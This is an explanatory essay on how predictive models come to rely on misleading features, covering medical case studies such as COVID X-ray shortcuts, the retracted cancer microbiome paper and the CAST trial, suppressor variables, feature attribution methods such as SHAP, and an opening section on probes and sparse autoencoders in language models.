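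A saliency map involves no intervention, so the team then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the swap raised the detector's estimated probability of COVID from about one in a million to about 50%. As negative controls, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, and only about four had a larger effect. In the positive image, the detector's estimated odds of COVID fell by a factor of about 280, but its estimated probability was still 99%, so the letter was not the only feature that mattered. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image also raised the estimate, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

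The letter therefore explains the detector's output but only predicts the disease. The images also contained real signs of COVID. Another kind of network, trained to make negative images look positive, altered the letters and borders but also made the lungs more opaque, as a radiologist would expect.

Testing a detector in a new hospital reveals shortcuts specific to the old one, but it can miss shortcuts that both hospitals share. Suppose that in both hospitals, 60% of patients with COVID and 40% of those without it are men. A detector that recognises only the patient's sex would have an AUC of 0.60 in each, and its performance would seem to transfer perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex in X-rays from new hospitals. Patient positioning also differed similarly in both of their datasets, so some of the remaining 0.26 may have come from shortcuts too. They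 concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because an AUC doesn't divide neatly into the contributions of separate features.

Some methods train a network to ignore where its images came from. They cannot work when all the positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another, because removing all information about the source also removes all information about the diagnosis. It is better to collect positive and negative images in the same places and process them identically.

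Shortcuts also occur outside X-rays and rushed pandemic research. In *Causality in digital medicine* (2021), a group interview, the computational biologist Caroline Uhler described networks trained on photographs from a 2017 skin cancer competition. The networks had learned to treat bandages as a sign of cancer.

### Microbes that were not in the tumours

Processing data after collection can create a shortcut. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (2020), by Poore, Knight and colleagues, appeared to show that each type of cancer has its own community of microbes. The team searched 18,116 samples from 33 types of cancer for microbial genetic material, then trained classifiers to recognise a cancer from its microbes. Most classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate. Some also worked on blood samples, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer.

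Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023, *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*) became suspicious because many of the classifiers relied on strange microbes, including some that live in the ocean or in extreme environments and had never been reported in humans. They reanalysed the data and found two errors.

One was that the original team had counted human DNA as bacterial:

> human DNA → false match in a database → recorded amount of a microbe

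The original team started with the reads (short stretches of genetic sequence) that had not matched the human genome. Matching is imperfect, so many human reads remained, an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million per sample in the three cancers that Gihawi and colleagues checked. The team then compared the reads with a database of about 60,000 microbial genomes. The database didn't include the human genome, but some of its bacterial genomes were unfinished drafts containing mislabelled human DNA. Human reads matched that DNA, so the software recorded those reads as bacterial.

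The original data gave an average of 560,000 reads of *Streptococcus* per bladder cancer sample, while Gihawi and colleagues found 36. They recreated the error for one tumour by using a database that contained only *Streptococcus* genomes. This produced 1.4 million matches, of which 98% were human DNA. Adding the human genome to the database cut the number of matches to 10,792.

This error alone doesn't explain why the classifiers were so accurate, since false counts need not differ from one cancer to another. The other error did make the cancers differ:

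> cancer type → adjustment of the data → recorded amount of a microbe

Different laboratories had sequenced the samples, so the original team transformed the counts to remove differences between batches. The transformation turned some identical counts into different numbers depending on the type of cancer. The genus *Hepandensovirus*, for example, was absent from every sample except one, which had two reads. Yet the transformation gave 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a rare cancer, the same value, and only 77 of the other 17,546 samples had a value that low. About half of the samples at or below that value were therefore adrenocortical carcinoma, compared with 0.4% of samples overall. One classifier for this cancer gave *Hepandensovirus* more weight than any other microbe.

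Gihawi and colleagues then ran a negative control. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every original count was zero, so the counts contained no information about cancer. They replaced the zeros with the transformed values and ran the original team's code. The resulting classifiers detected a median of 94% of the tumours of each type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 classifiers were at least as accurate as the published ones.

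Testing on held-out samples does not expose this kind of error if the transformation has already added the same artefact to them. *Hepandensovirus* values were predictive features, since they improved prediction on samples that a classifier had never seen, but they reflected how the software had processed the samples rather than the tumours themselves.

Gihawi and colleagues could not tell exactly where the transformation went wrong. The original team defended it in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024), pointing out that the software never received the cancer types. But even without that information, software can add a signal that identifies a cancer type. Suppose one laboratory sequenced most of the samples of a rare cancer, and the software subtracts 0.2 from all of that laboratory's values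 to make them comparable with the rest. Every zero from that laboratory becomes −0.2, which a classifier can use to recognise the cancer. This may not be what happened here.

As part of the defence, Sepich-Poore and colleagues also ran new analyses comparing the raw and transformed data within each sequencing centre. Classifiers did equally well on both and relied on similar microbes, which is evidence that the transformation was not the only source of the signal. These analyses cannot rule out artificial marks that distinguish one centre from another, because each comparison used samples from only one centre. They also cannot rule out misread human DNA as a source of the signal, because it was already in the raw counts.

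Sepich-Poore and colleagues reported that only about 1% of the genomes in their original databases contained human DNA. But 1% of 60,000 genomes is 600, which could produce many false matches when each sample contains millions of human reads. They also objected that Gihawi and colleagues had used a more complete human genome that did not exist in 2020. That is a fair defence of the team's competence, but it doesn't show that the reads were bacterial. Their best argument was a new analysis with a cleaned database and more thorough removal of human DNA, in which they still found differences between cancers.

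*Nature* retracted the original paper on 26 June 2024, after other papers had cited it 610 times. All of its authors agreed to the retraction (Retraction Watch, *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA*, 2024). Knight nevertheless maintained that the main conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science* (Becker's Hospital Review).

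More than a dozen studies had reused the data. In one, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had predicted patients' survival and response to drugs from the microbes in their tumours. They withdrew the study in *Retraction Note* (2025) after they repeated the analysis with updated methods and could not reproduce their results.

Researchers still disagree about how much microbial signal tumours contain. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the original team's cleaned data with another group's analysis of the same tumours. For about 20 of the 24 cancers, the microbes in one dataset were more similar to those found for the same cancer in the other dataset than to those found for different cancers. Both datasets also reliably detected human papillomavirus in head and neck tumours, where clinical tests had already established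 which patients were infected. Both were poor at detecting *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach cancer and hepatitis B virus in liver cancer.

The agreement makes errors in either group's software a less likely explanation for the differences between cancers. Ma and colleagues take it as proof that the differences are biological and not artefacts of processing, but both groups worked from the same sequenced samples, so microbes that contaminated those samples in a hospital or laboratory could appear in both datasets. The papillomavirus result is more convincing because it agrees with tests done by other means.

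Problems like these are easy to miss if nobody tests a classifier on new data. *The multi-omics fallacy in microbiome science* (Lewandowski, 2026) cites a review of 102 studies that trained classifiers on human gut microbes. Only 12% of the studies reported an AUC from a truly independent dataset. Even a test on an independent dataset may miss the problem if that dataset went through the same faulty processing.

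### Asthma and pneumonia

In the X-ray and microbiome studies, the misleading features had no effect on anyone's health. Some misleading features in medical records do affect a patient's outcome, because they change how doctors treat the patient.

In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. One of their programs learned that patients with a history of asthma were *less* likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), explain that the pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than other patients. Asthma therefore affected survival in two opposite ways:

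> asthma → intensive care → lower risk of death
>
> asthma → more dangerous pneumonia → higher risk of death

Caruana (2017), in *IDEA2017*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which would also lower their risk.

As an invented example, suppose that pneumonia kills 20% of people with asthma who stay at home and 5% of those in intensive care. If 90% of people with asthma go to intensive care, their overall death rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. If 11% of other patients die, asthma correctly predicts a higher chance of survival. But if a hospital acts on that prediction by sending everyone with asthma home, their death rate rises to 20% and the prediction becomes wrong.

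Asthma is part of the process that determines who survives, so it is not a shortcut in the same sense as a letter on an X-ray. But it affects survival partly through the doctors' decisions. The mistake is to confuse the risk of death *under the care that patients received*, which the records show, with the risk *without hospital care*, which a doctor needs to know when deciding whether to admit someone.

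Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the mistake, because those patients would have received the same care, so the asthma rule would make the predictions more accurate. Whether the rule is a flaw depends on the model's purpose. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana judged such a model good for health insurers but needing repair before being used to choose treatments. Insurers may reasonably want to predict outcomes under existing care.

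Neural networks were the most accurate models in the original project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned the asthma rule, but they could see and correct it. They were more worried about similar rules that might be hidden in the networks, such as one about pregnant women, who might also receive especially intensive treatment.

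Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a new type of model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The model graphs each feature's effect, and its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than that of the other methods they compared. The asthma rule appeared again, along with two similar rules in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients with lung disease or past chest pain had also received earlier or more intensive care, but they recommended investigating further before anyone changed the model.

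Deleting asthma from the model removes the false reassurance but does not account for the extra danger asthma poses. Other features, such as wheezing, may carry some of the same information. Someone can redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk, but the size of the increase has to come mostly from medical knowledge, since the records contain few people with asthma who went without intensive treatment.

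### When doctors order tests

Doctors' decisions can also predict outcomes without affecting them. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) used the records of 669,452 patients at two large Boston hospitals to study how well 272 kinds of laboratory test predicted three-year survival. For each test, they separated the result from the circumstances of the order, such as the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test.

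Whether a doctor had ordered a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included cholesterol and other routine check-up tests, they were less likely to die.

Agniel and colleagues identified 174 tests for which the timing, the result or both improved on a prediction of survival from age, sex and race alone. For 118 of these tests (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

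White blood cell counts show how this happens. An abnormal count can be a sign of infection, leukaemia or other serious illness. But the time of day mattered more:

| Time of the test | White blood cell count | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally low | 93.0% |
| 4 pm | Abnormally high | 91.4% |

Doctors rarely test someone's blood at 4 am unless they are worried. The patient's illness is a common cause of the timing and the outcome:

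> severity of illness → doctor's concern → time of the test
>
> severity of illness → risk of death

Moving every 4 am test to the afternoon would not prevent deaths, except perhaps through better sleep. It would also make the time of the test useless as a predictor, just as moving a barometer's needle by hand makes it useless for predicting the weather. Agniel and colleagues found that the link between test time and survival arises only partly because patients tested at night are usually staying in hospital.

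These comparisons used one kind of test at a time, so they don't show that timing would beat a full set of laboratory results. The results also remained useful, since the best model used both timing and results for 127 of the 210 tests with two consecutive measurements.

Agniel and colleagues object to treating the timing as noise, because it carries information about a doctor's judgement that may not be recorded in any other form. Hospitals have good reason to use it to identify patients in danger. But the timing can mislead researchers studying biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients, which researchers first attributed to the body clock. Researchers later found that at least part of the rhythm arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

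One response is to measure how much a model depends on the pattern of testing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* includes control analyses to measure this for a model that predicts complications from series of blood tests. The paper acknowledges that doctors often order a test because they already suspect a problem, and that the choice of tests may reveal something about the patient.

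### Suppressing a marker of death

The timing of a blood test is an obviously poor target for treatment, but irregular heartbeats looked like a much better one. People who have had a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats were a known risk factor for death after a heart attack and that doctors often prescribed drugs to treat them. It seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the beats would save lives.

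The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this directly. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, twenty-seven medical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. The patients had survived a heart attack and had extra heartbeats that caused mild symptoms or none. Each patient first tried one or more of three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, and could continue only if a drug suppressed the extra beats. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* gives the required reduction as 80–90%. The researchers then randomly assigned the remaining patients to either a drug that had suppressed their extra beats or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

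This design ruled out two possible explanations for a disappointing result. The researchers had already selected patients in whom the drugs suppressed the beats, so a failure to suppress them could not be the reason. Random assignment also meant that sicker patients were not systematically more likely to receive a drug.

In April 1989, the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* gives the causes of death among 1,498 patients after an average of ten months:

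| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Not related to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed a marker that predicted death, and the death rate more than doubled.

One reading of this result is that the extra beats predicted death without causing it, perhaps because a damaged heart both produces extra beats and is more likely to fail. Another reading is that the beats did contribute to some deaths, but the drugs caused other harm that outweighed the benefit of suppressing them.

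The rise in deaths does not decide between these readings. If the beats were harmless, suppressing them would have left the death rate unchanged, so the drugs must have done some harm by another route on either reading. What remains uncertain is whether suppressing the beats also did some good. The trial measured only the sum of the two effects:

$$\text{change in death rate} = \text{harm by other routes} - \text{benefit of suppressing the beats}$$

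Mortality was 4.8 percentage points higher on treatment than on placebo. If suppression had no benefit, the treatment's other harm was 4.8 points. Suppression could have prevented at most the deaths that occurred on placebo, which were 3.5% of patients, and in that case the other harm was 8.3 points. Any combination between these extremes fits the totals equally well.

A drug that affects the heart in several ways can change the outcome without acting through the extra beats, so it is not an intervention on them in Woodward's sense. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing these beats does not improve survival and can increase mortality. The trial strongly supports the paper's advice not to give these patients encainide or flecainide. But the broader conclusion attributes the harm to suppression, when it may have come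 from the drugs' other effects.

Most of the additional deaths involved irregular heartbeats, which suggests that the drugs set off dangerous rhythms even as they suppressed the milder extra beats. But nonfatal irregular rhythms were no more common on the drugs than on placebo. Eleven patients on the drugs died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with 3 on placebo, so the drugs may have made some hearts less able to withstand one. The researchers concluded that the mechanism was unknown.

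The researchers continued the trial with moricizine and changed the rules to enrol patients at higher risk of serious irregular heartbeats, who should have had more to gain if suppression was beneficial (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped this part early too, in August 1991, again because of excess deaths. Failure with a third drug makes a large benefit from suppression less likely. But all three drugs block sodium channels, which heart cells use to transmit electrical signals, so they may have shared a harmful side effect. Treatments that suppress the beats by unrelated means would give better evidence, as comparisons between different kinds of drug have done for cholesterol.

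## Features a model relies on that are unrelated to the outcome

A model can rely on a feature that carries no information about the outcome. For example, if one electrode on a person's scalp picks up a brain signal mixed with electrical noise from the heart, and another picks up only the noise, subtracting the second reading from the first leaves only the brain signal. The best model therefore gives the two electrodes equally large weights, even though the second carries no information about the brain signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this example to warn neuroscientists that a large weight does not show where in the brain a signal occurs.

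The noise electrode is a *suppressor*, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

### Why the best model uses a suppressor

Real noise rarely cancels perfectly, so a more general example is useful. The target $Y$ is +1 or −1 equally often, and there are two features:

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

$H_1$ and $H_2$ are normally distributed noise with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. Neither depends on $Y$, so $X_2$ alone predicts $Y$ no better than a coin toss. But $X_2$ is a partial record of the noise in $X_1$, and a model can use it to remove some of that noise by subtracting a multiple $k$ of $X_2$ from $X_1$. The signal stays intact, because $X_2$ contains none of it, and the variance of the noise becomes

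$$\mathrm{Var}(H_1 - kH_2) = s_1^2 - 2kcs_1s_2 + k^2s_2^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero shows that the variance is smallest when $k = cs_1/s_2$. The best weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ therefore satisfy

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

With noise of this kind, no other classifier of any form is more accurate. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the model with $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$. The ratio is −0.8 × 0.894 / 0.707 = −1.01, so the feature unrelated to the outcome gets slightly more weight than the only feature that contains the signal.

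| Features used | Variance of the remaining noise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $X_2$ only | No signal to recover | 50% |
| $X_1$ only | 0.8 | 87% |
| Both | 0.288 | 97% |

Adding $X_2$ eliminates about three quarters of the errors. A suppressor can have a much larger weight than $X_2$ has here. The ratio of its weight to the informative feature's grows as $s_2$ shrinks, because the model has to multiply $X_2$ by more when $X_2$ records the noise faintly. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the suppressor has twice the weight of the informative feature.

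Suppressors can be ordinary features. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. In an invented example, healthy people have a blood pressure of 115 at age 30 and 135 at age 70, and the disease adds 20 at any age. A reading of 135 is then normal for a 70-year-old but a sign of disease in a 30-year-old. Age alone doesn't help predict who is ill, but a good model subtracts half a point of blood pressure for each year of age. Someone who saw the negative weight on age might wrongly conclude that growing older protects people from the disease.

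Statisticians have known about suppression for decades, but according to *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, few clinical researchers recognise it. Using a simple model with visible weights, as the pneumonia researchers did, doesn't avoid the problem, because you can't tell from the model alone whether age predicts the disease or corrects another measurement.

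### What attribution methods report

Wilming and colleagues showed mathematically that most of the popular feature attribution methods they analyzed give importance to the suppressor in the two-feature example.

Take a case where $X_1 = -0.2$ and $X_2 = -1$. From $X_1$ alone, −1 would be the better guess. But the low value of $X_2$ suggests that noise has pulled $X_1$ down, and the corrected value is −0.2 + 1.01 = 0.81, so the model predicts +1. Six methods give these results:

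| Method | What it measures | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes as the feature's value rises | 1 | −1.01 |
| LIME | The weights of a simple model fitted to the outputs for similar inputs (shown relative to $X_1$) | 1 | −1.01 |
| SHAP (usual version) | The feature's share of the difference between this output and the average output | −0.20 | +1.01 |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient, added up along a path from an all-zero input to this one | −0.20 | +1.01 |
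| Permutation importance | The fall in accuracy after shuffling the feature's values between cases | 47 points | 16 points |
| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change to the input that brings it to the point where the prediction flips | −0.40 | +0.41 |

SHAP and integrated gradients both attribute the positive prediction entirely to $X_2$, and the counterfactual explanation recommends changing both features by about the same amount. These results are arithmetically correct. The methods measure how the model's output or accuracy depends on its inputs, and this model does depend on $X_2$. Most of the calculations do not take into account whether $X_2$ is related to $Y$.

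Researchers often check an attribution by removing the highly ranked features and seeing whether the model gets worse. The suppressor would pass this check too, since accuracy falls from 97% to 87% without it. Shuffling $X_2$ lowers accuracy further, to 81%, because the model then subtracts noise unrelated to the noise in $X_1$.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested many of the same methods on artificial images where they knew which pixels were related to the target. Most of the methods could not distinguish those pixels from suppressors.

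Wilming and colleagues also introduced a minimum standard for attribution methods, the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if every feature to which it gives significant importance is statistically associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution methods need this property whenever people use them to look for scientific discoveries, identify possible interventions or check a model against expert knowledge.

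The standard also matters for fairness. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex might be using a link between sex and job performance. It might instead be correcting a test score that sex distorts. Haufe and colleagues point out that in this second case, the weight helps remove the influence of sex from the prediction. An auditor who looks only at the importance score can't tell which is happening.

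The statistical association property is not enough to make a method's results explanatory, because a barometer reading is associated with storms but doesn't cause them. The property can also be too strict. For example, suppose a hallway light has a switch at each end and is on whenever the switches are in opposite positions. If people leave each switch up or down at random, the position of one switch is statistically unrelated to whether the light is on, even though flipping either switch always changes the light. A method with the property would have to give both switches zero importance, although both are part of the mechanism. The property works best for features that act separately.

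### A correction for linear models

For a linear model, Haufe and colleagues' 2013 paper gives a simple remedy, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the features:

$$\mathbf{a} = \mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}$$

In the two-feature example, we can set $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -cs_1/s_2$. The corrected score for the suppressor is

$$a_2 = \mathrm{Cov}(X_1,X_2)\,w_1 + \mathrm{Var}(X_2)\,w_2 = cs_1s_2 - \frac{cs_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2 = 0$$

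With the numbers above, this is 0.506 − 1.012 × 0.5 = 0. The variance of $X_1$ is 1.8 (1 from $Y$ and 0.8 from the noise), so the corrected score for $X_1$ is 1.8 − 1.012 × 0.506 = 1.29.

The correction works because each corrected score equals the covariance between that feature and the model's output. The best model removes all the noise that $X_2$ can account for, so its output doesn't correlate with $X_2$.

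The original weights are still the right ones for some purposes. Engineers building a device that lets paralysed patients communicate need to extract the brain signal as accurately as possible, so they should use the weights as they are. Haufe and colleagues contrast these engineers with a surgeon, who needs to know which parts of the brain produce the signal before operating. The surgeon could remove the wrong tissue by relying on the same weights.

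The correlation is zero only if the model has learned the best weights. If it subtracts too much or too little of $X_2$, some correlation remains. The correction also does not remove shortcuts such as a hospital's style of lettering, because these are correlated with the diagnosis in a badly collected dataset.

Non-linear models need a more complicated correction. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, approximate a model near one input with a linear model, then convert the linear model's weights in a similar way. In tests on data where the relevant features were known, their method gave less importance to irrelevant features than other methods did.

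### True to the model or true to the data

Many people use attributions to understand a model rather than the world, and for them a high score for a suppressor is correct and useful. If the noise electrode came loose and returned random readings, a model that relied on it would become much less accurate, and its engineers would want to know that in advance. In the terms used for the barometer, the suppressor explains the model's output but is unrelated to the outcome.

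Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that an attribution can be faithful to either, and that the right choice depends on its purpose. They compare two versions of SHAP. Both use Shapley values, which come from game theory and were designed to share a team's winnings among its players. The method reveals a case's features one at a time, records how much the model's expected output changes at each step, and averages over every possible order:

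$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \left[v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $R$ is an order in which to reveal them, $S_R$ is the set of features that come before feature $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when the features in $S$ are known. The versions differ in how they calculate $v$:

$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S] \qquad \text{or} \qquad v(S) = E[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

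The observational version, on the left, uses the known features to update expectations about the unknown ones. The interventional version sets the known features and leaves the others at their usual distribution. This intervention changes the model's inputs, so it shows what affects the model's output, not what affects the outcome in the world.

Only the interventional version always gives a score of zero to a feature the model ignores. Chen and colleagues trained a model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths. The observational version gave importance to body mass index, which was not in the model, because body mass index correlates with features the model did use.

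The interventional version of SHAP is more helpful to someone who has been refused a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then changed each applicant's features to the average value, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell far faster when they followed the interventional rankings. Those rankings would help an applicant change the bank's decision, but following them would not necessarily make the applicant more likely to repay.

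The observational version did better in a test that used real gene activity from patients with leukaemia. The test simulated a drug response that depended only on noise and 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000. The model trained on this data was of a type that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The observational version recovered more of the 40 genes because it shared credit with correlated genes that the model had left out. A different model that spread its weights across correlated genes achieved much the same result in seconds, while the observational calculation took six hours.

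This is a fair test of whether a method can find causes when every cause is in the dataset and there are no hidden common causes. Breast tumours are a harder case because the expression of thousands of genes correlates with the rate of cell division. A method that shares credit among correlated genes would credit many of them, whether or not they affect survival. Such a method is true to the data in that it reflects the correlations, but these may not reflect the mechanism.

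The observational version doesn't even exclude suppressors. In the case above, where $X_1 = -0.2$ and $X_2 = -1$, it gives $X_2$ a score of 0.52 and $X_1$ 0.29. This is reasonable in one sense, since $X_2$ is informative once $X_1$ is known.

Researchers still disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional version for almost everything, because the observational version conflates association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer the observational version for managing risk. They object that the interventional version tests the model on combinations of feature values that never occur, which can greatly inflate the scores of correlated features.

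Changing a model's input is also different from changing what that input measures. If someone edits the noise electrode's reading in a data file, the model's output changes. If they instead make the person's heart beat faster, both electrodes pick up the change and the model cancels it out. Haufe and colleagues' 2026 paper uses a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The answer depends on the intervention.

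### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The defence of attributions as descriptions of the model assumes that they describe it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found reasons to doubt this for images. They trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs using three sets of pictures. In the first set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and the third had none.

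Networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. If attributions reveal what a network has learned, they should have given the watermark much more importance in these networks than in the others.

Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods to the same test pictures with and without the watermark. Adding the watermark roughly doubled the importance the methods assigned to the area it covered, whichever pictures the network had been trained on. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue or an irrelevant mark during training explained no more than 3%.

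A highlighted watermark is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a shortcut. It's less clear that the attributions misdescribe the networks, because even a network that has never seen a watermark may react to one. Networks trained without watermarks did become slightly less accurate when some of the test pictures had them. Stronger evidence of a problem with the attributions came when the team reversed the numbers that represent brightness and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information and the networks did equally well, but two of the attribution methods now gave the watermarked area *less* importance than the same area without a watermark.

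DeGrave and colleagues' letter swaps avoided this problem, because they tested the X-ray detector's reliance on the letters directly.

### Customers who report bugs

Even a perfect description of a model can mislead someone who wants to change the outcome it predicts. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues warn about this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which is part of the documentation for the SHAP software. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained a model to predict who would renew. Because they had written the simulation, they knew the true effect of every feature.

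| Feature | Pattern that SHAP found in the model | True effect on renewal of increasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more likely to renew | None |
| Discount | Larger discount, less likely to renew | Small increase |
| Advertising aimed at the customer | More advertising, more likely to renew | None |
| Strength of the local economy | Stronger economy, more likely to renew | Increase |

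Customers who reported more bugs renewed more often because they needed the product more. They used it heavily, so they met more bugs, and they also took the trouble to report them:

> need for the product → bugs reported
>
> need for the product → renewal

Encountering a bug made customers slightly less likely to renew, so adding bugs would not help a company keep them. Its accountants could still use bug reports to forecast revenue.

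The discounts were misleading in a similar way. Sales staff gave the largest ones to customers who seemed least interested, so the model linked discounts with leaving. Advertising had no effect, but the company spent more of it on heavy users and customers with a recent upgrade, who were both more likely to renew. The software favours simple models, so it could use advertising as a summary of those two causes. This mistake is more dangerous than the one about bugs because it's believable that advertising increases renewals.

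All of these features were associated with renewal, so checking for suppressors would not have caught the mistakes. Dillon and colleagues adjusted for the other features by predicting both advertising and renewal from them, then testing whether the unpredicted parts were related. They correctly found no evidence that advertising had an effect, but got the wrong answer for discounts because the data did not include how much each customer needed the product. The model was right about the economy because, in the simulation, the economy varied independently of everything else that affected renewal.

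### Explanations that change beliefs about causes

People may make this kind of mistake more readily when a model comes with explanations. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022), Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people to advise a friend who wanted a higher salary. They asked about nine factors. Some plausibly affect pay (e.g. an advanced degree), some are more likely to result from it (e.g. renting a penthouse), and others seem irrelevant (e.g. owning an office plant).

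One group only answered questions about the factors. Another also learned that an AI system had used them to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The last group saw the prediction and a counterfactual explanation for every factor. One explanation was that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Each participant rated how strongly they expected people with each factor, such as owning a plant, to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to try to earn more. The explanations did not significantly change the expectations of people who already knew about the prediction (p = 0.36), but they did make people more willing to recommend acting on the factors (p < 0.001).

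The effect was small, and a recommendation is only an indirect measure of what someone believes about causes. Tešić and Hahn also invented the explanations, which all implied that a factor would help. But they found the effect again in a larger experiment with 271 people, in which some participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with a higher salary does not necessarily cause it. Among those who saw the explanations, the note reduced willingness to recommend the factors (p = 0.01) to about the level among people who saw only the prediction.

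## Features inside a language model that can be read but are not used

Most of the features discussed so far have been inputs to a model, such as a pixel, a gene's expression or a customer's discount. A language model also computes a huge number of values between reading a prompt and producing an answer, and any of these could be a feature. Many of them predict the answer or some property of it, but a value can predict the answer without affecting it.

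### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. For every token in the text, the model keeps a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one reads these lists and adds to the numbers in them. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and those from the last layer determine the probabilities of the next token.

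Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers look for *directions*, which are patterns across the whole list. A probe learns one such direction. To build a probe for truth, researchers collect activations from statements that they know to be true or false and train a small classifier to tell them apart:

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is the direction the probe learned and $b$ is a constant. If $s$ is positive, the probe predicts that the statement is true.

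Researchers who build a probe have to choose the property in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations themselves, without any labels, and describes each list of activations as a combination of a few of them:

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Each $d_i$ is the dictionary direction for one feature, and $f_i$ measures how active that feature is on a particular token. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction of $h$ but limits or penalises activity, so most of the $f_i$ are zero.

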